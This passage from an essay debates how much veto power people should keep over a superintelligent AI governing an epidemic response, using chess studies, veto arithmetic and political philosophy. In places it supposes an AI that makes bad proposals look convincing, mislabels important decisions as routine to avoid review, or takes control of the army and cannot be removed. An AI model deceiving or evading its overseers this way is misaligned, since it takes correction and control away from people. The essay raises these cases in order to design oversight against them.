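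However, unequal teams still did considerably better than Leela alone when an "oracle" chose the move by simulating how the opponent would respond. The weaker player had a few valuable moves, but the ordinary methods could not find them. A cabinet might likewise be right on a few very important occasions and still do harm by using its veto, because it couldn't tell which occasions those were.

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish between measuring a team of a person and a program against the person alone and against the program alone, since the team may do better than the person but worse than the program. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person who intervenes in a far stronger program's choices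 an "asymmetric error channel", with many ways to spoil a good move and few to improve it.

So the record supports Bentham's Bulldog on a contest of skill between an honest expert and an amateur. But if someone had bribed Carlsen to lose, an amateur who understood little of his strategy could still stop him from giving away his queen. Even an honest expert may have a blind spot. In 2023, researchers exposed one in a very strong Go program, which sometimes failed to detect that a large group of its stones was about to be captured. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit it and won 14 of 15 games. Ministers also have to decide what they are trying to achieve, whereas chess and Go have a fixed goal.

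### How much is a veto worth?

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are errors. People block 500 of the 10,000, which prevents 20 errors but also stops 480 good choices. They are four times better than chance, because blocking 500 decisions at random would have caught about five errors. Yet 96% of their objections are mistaken. If an error costs L and a wrongful block costs c, the veto is worthwhile only if

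20 × L > 480 × c

which means that an error must cost more than 24 times as much as a wrongful block.

A human veto is unlikely to do more good than harm for decisions people can easily correct later, such as how to distribute masks among hospitals. It is much more likely to do so for irreversible ones. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible, and an error in one of them does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, while an error in any of the other 9,900 does only five times as much. If people are equally good at spotting errors in both groups, a veto over everything does net harm equal to about 181 wrongful blocks. A veto over only the irreversible decisions does net good equal to about 195.

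Blocking an irreversible step can also do little harm, because people can often take the same step a year later. But refusing to act is sometimes irreversible too. On the earlier figures for the cabinet's epidemic, wrongly releasing the vaccine is only about four times as bad as wrongly holding it back. At least 21% of the cabinet's objections would have to be right to justify using its veto here, so a cabinet that was wrong in 96% of them should not use it.

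By this calculation, the veto does worse as the AI improves. The next table assumes that people still catch a fifth of the errors and block about 4.8% of the good choices.

| AI's errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors people catch | Good choices people block | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 480 | 24 wrongful blocks |
| 10 | 2 | 484 | 242 wrongful blocks |
| 1 | 0.2 | 485 | about 2,400 wrongful blocks |

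People would probably also catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors, since the obvious ones would disappear first. If only one of their 500 objections were right, an error would have to do more than 499 times as much harm as a wrongful block for the veto to do more good than harm. If none were right, the veto could only do harm, however terrible the AI's errors were. People could even do worse than chance against a treacherous AI that made its bad proposals look more convincing than its good ones.

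If humans almost never catch the advisor's mistakes, their right to overrule it also gives them false security. A government that relied on that right might neglect protections that require less insight, such as trying a policy in one region first.

Two changes would make the veto more useful. The first is to reduce the harm from wrongful blocks. If an objection sent the decision to a second, independent AI for a week's review instead of stopping it, a mistaken objection would usually delay the decision by only a week. The second is to make people better at spotting errors. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted chess ideas unknown in human play from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better in test positions. But if it takes a grandmaster to learn new ideas from such a program,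 most ministers could not expect to learn as much from a superintelligence.

### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Even if people caught no mistakes and every veto made matters worse, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave the AI a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them, but he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that those people should be in charge. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this does not entitle her to take away his cigarettes.

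Estlund argues that a government may impose laws on people only if its right to do so has a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept (he calls them "qualified", which excludes crazy or vicious ones). Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so rule by the wise, which he named "epistocracy", fails this test even if wise people exist. He also doubts that picking rulers by education would be safe, because educated people may share biases that nobody has yet identified.

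Estlund cares about results. If fairness were enough, he points out, we could settle laws by flipping a coin. He thinks democracy has authority even if some alternative would decide better, because it tends to decide better than chance and reasonable people can accept its justification.

His argument is weaker against a superintelligence that makes forecasts than against a council of professors. After enough years, its record of forecasting epidemics might be so good that no reasonable person could deny its skill. Rule by the educated is also insulting partly because it raises one group of citizens above another, which a superintelligence would not do. But reasonable people would still disagree about its moral judgement. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much welfare they produce, could not both be expected to accept its views on euthanasia. If those views can't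 be verified, either could reasonably reject them.

Estlund allows for authority without consent in an emergency. If a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, the passenger can have a duty to obey, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. An AI directing rescuers after an earthquake might have this kind of authority. It would end with the emergency and not extend to the national budget.

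Other philosophers think the right to take part in politics matters only for its results. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer, which we should exchange for a better tool if we find one. He argues that voters exercise power over other people, and that those people have a right not to suffer from incompetent decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that has paid attention to the evidence.

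Bentham's Bulldog finds this view plausible. He notes that few people object to denying children the vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. Both examples are weaker support than they seem. Children get the vote when they grow up, whereas adults would never catch up with a superintelligence. Scientists choose which cancer drugs to develop, but elected governments decide how much public money to spend on the research, and patients can refuse treatment.

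A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought's site distinguished political power from control over one's own life. Most people already have very little political power, the reader wrote, and they might live more freely under a benevolent AI emperor. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that one person's influence on the government of a large democracy is close to zero. But millions of voters together have a great deal of influence, and the emperor would be another example of Pettit's kind master.

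The right to take part seems unlikely to outweigh everything else. If elections led to a war that killed a million people, and an AI would have prevented it, having had a vote would hardly make up for those deaths. The better defence of participation rests on its results. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because governments that face elections have a reason to prevent them. An AI that already cared about everyone would not need that reason, but people would need some protection in case it stopped caring.

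### Rulers whom people can remove

Bentham's Bulldog describes representative democracy as already a kind of handoff, since voters let politicians decide for them. But voters can take the power back. A prime minister who loses an election has to leave even if she thinks the voters are wrong. She also lives under her government's laws and pays its taxes. An AI that nobody could dismiss would be more like a hereditary monarch, even if people had voted to install it.

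An elected AI would fit the comparison better, and Forethought's interview mentions a possible "President Claude". It could serve for four years and make decisions without anyone's approval, and voters could then replace it with a person or a different AI. Voters would not need to understand its reasoning to notice whether hospitals had improved. But the election would protect them only if people or systems independent of the AI counted the votes and someone else could run the government the day after it lost.

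In emergencies, the Roman Republic gave a dictator exceptional power, usually for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office on time. In 82 BC Sulla took the post without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the state. The time limit had worked while dictators depended on institutions they did not control, so a fixed term for an AI would offer little protection if the AI also ran the army and the power grid.

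### Votes for digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control could itself disenfranchise most of the future population. He expects nearly all future beings with feelings to be digital minds, because computers could run them in enormous numbers. If only humans could vote, almost everyone affected by political decisions would have no say in them. Giving digital minds political rights would follow the liberal tradition of extending rights to those whose interests are at stake. But because digital minds would greatly outnumber people, it would also in effect hand control to them.

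He argues that the number of digital minds makes the issue important even if they are unlikely to be conscious. Suppose 10 trillion digital minds exist alongside 10 billion people, and there is a 1% chance that the digital minds can feel anything. The expected number that can feel is 100 billion, ten times the number of people. That is a good reason not to treat them cruelly, but a much weaker reason to give them votes, because there is a 99% chance that people would be giving up control of their governments to machines with nothing at stake.

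The argument also assumes that a being with feelings should have a vote. Animals have feelings, but countries protect them with laws rather than votes. People could likewise forbid cruelty to digital minds and appoint guardians to speak for them in court. They could also wait to create trillions of such minds until they knew more, which would disenfranchise nobody because those minds would not yet exist. Bentham's Bulldog would doubt that people can be trusted to do this, with good reason given how they treat farm animals.

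If each copy of an AI had a vote, the owner of a data centre in a country with 50 million voters could also win any election by running 50 million and one copies of an obedient program. A commenter at Forethought predicted that powerful people would do this. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he supports a handoff only to virtuous AIs, and that AIs under a corporation's sway presumably would not be virtuous. The commenter replied that the owners could make the AIs virtuous until they had the vote and rewrite them afterwards. That seems right as long as anyone can still rewrite the AIs.

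The commenter also questioned whether there would be so many digital minds, since developers might prefer to build a few very large ones. If each had one vote, they would hardly affect an election.

Protecting digital minds and letting a superintelligence govern are also separate proposals. A superintelligence might have no feelings, and it might not protect the digital minds that do. So people who worry about digital suffering could favour strong legal protection now and still oppose handing government over to a superintelligence.

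### Dividing the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog offers his opponents a compromise in which people would control the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens on and around Earth than in distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach. Someone who wanted to preserve ordinary human life and someone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible might therefore both get nearly everything they wanted.

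He admits that some uses of distant space might horrify people, such as filling it with vast numbers of beings whose lives were barely worth living. It is also unclear what would make the AIs keep the agreement once they had most of the resources. The compromise changes very little for a cabinet facing an epidemic, because people would still have the last word on what happens on Earth.

A more practical division would have people decide questions of value and irreversible steps, and let AI decide the rest. Britain has divided monetary policy in a similar way since 1997. The government sets a target for inflation, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances, but did not do so in the first 25 years. Parliament can change the arrangement by passing a law.

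Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful for setting objectives and handling exceptions after they stop being useful for choosing moves. Correspondence chess already provides a small example. Programs can find the best move under any set of rules, but the players' federation considered a new tie-break to make the contests more competitive when nearly every game ended in a draw. The division of work in the epidemic might look like this.

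| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which warehouse supplies which clinic | AI | People can correct mistakes the next day |
| How much schooling to give up to prevent one death | People | The answer depends on values |
| Whether to release the vaccine nationwide | People, by a deadline | Nobody can take back an injection, but delay costs lives |
| Whether to put the army under AI control | People, without a deadline | They might never get control back, and waiting usually costs little |

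Someone would have to decide which row a new decision belonged to. If the AI did this, it could label an important choice as routine. If people sorted all 10,000 decisions, they would lose much of the time the division was meant to save. They could instead list in advance the subjects they would always decide themselves, such as weapons, elections and changes to the AI, and have auditors check a random sample of the rest. If 100 of the 9,900 decisions labeled routine should have gone to people, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

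A sample might still miss the combined effect of many small decisions. An AI could close one rural clinic a month for good practical reasons, and after ten years there would be 120 fewer clinics, although nobody had chosen to abandon rural medicine. People could guard against this by making the AI's authority expire every few years, so that a parliament would have to look at the overall result before renewing it.

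Values can't be kept entirely separate from technical work either, as Douglas's rat pathologists showed. An AI that allocates hospital beds needs a rule for choosing between a young patient and an old one. People can set that rule and decide how cautious the AI should be about risks, but they will not foresee every case. The AI would have to ask about cases its instructions didn't cover, and someone would have to be available to answer.

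The default when nobody answers would also matter. For the vaccine, a sensible law might give ministers two days to object and then let the release go ahead. If the release was right, that delay would lead to about 860 deaths, based on the earlier figures. For control of the army, a lack of response should count as a refusal, however long it lasted.
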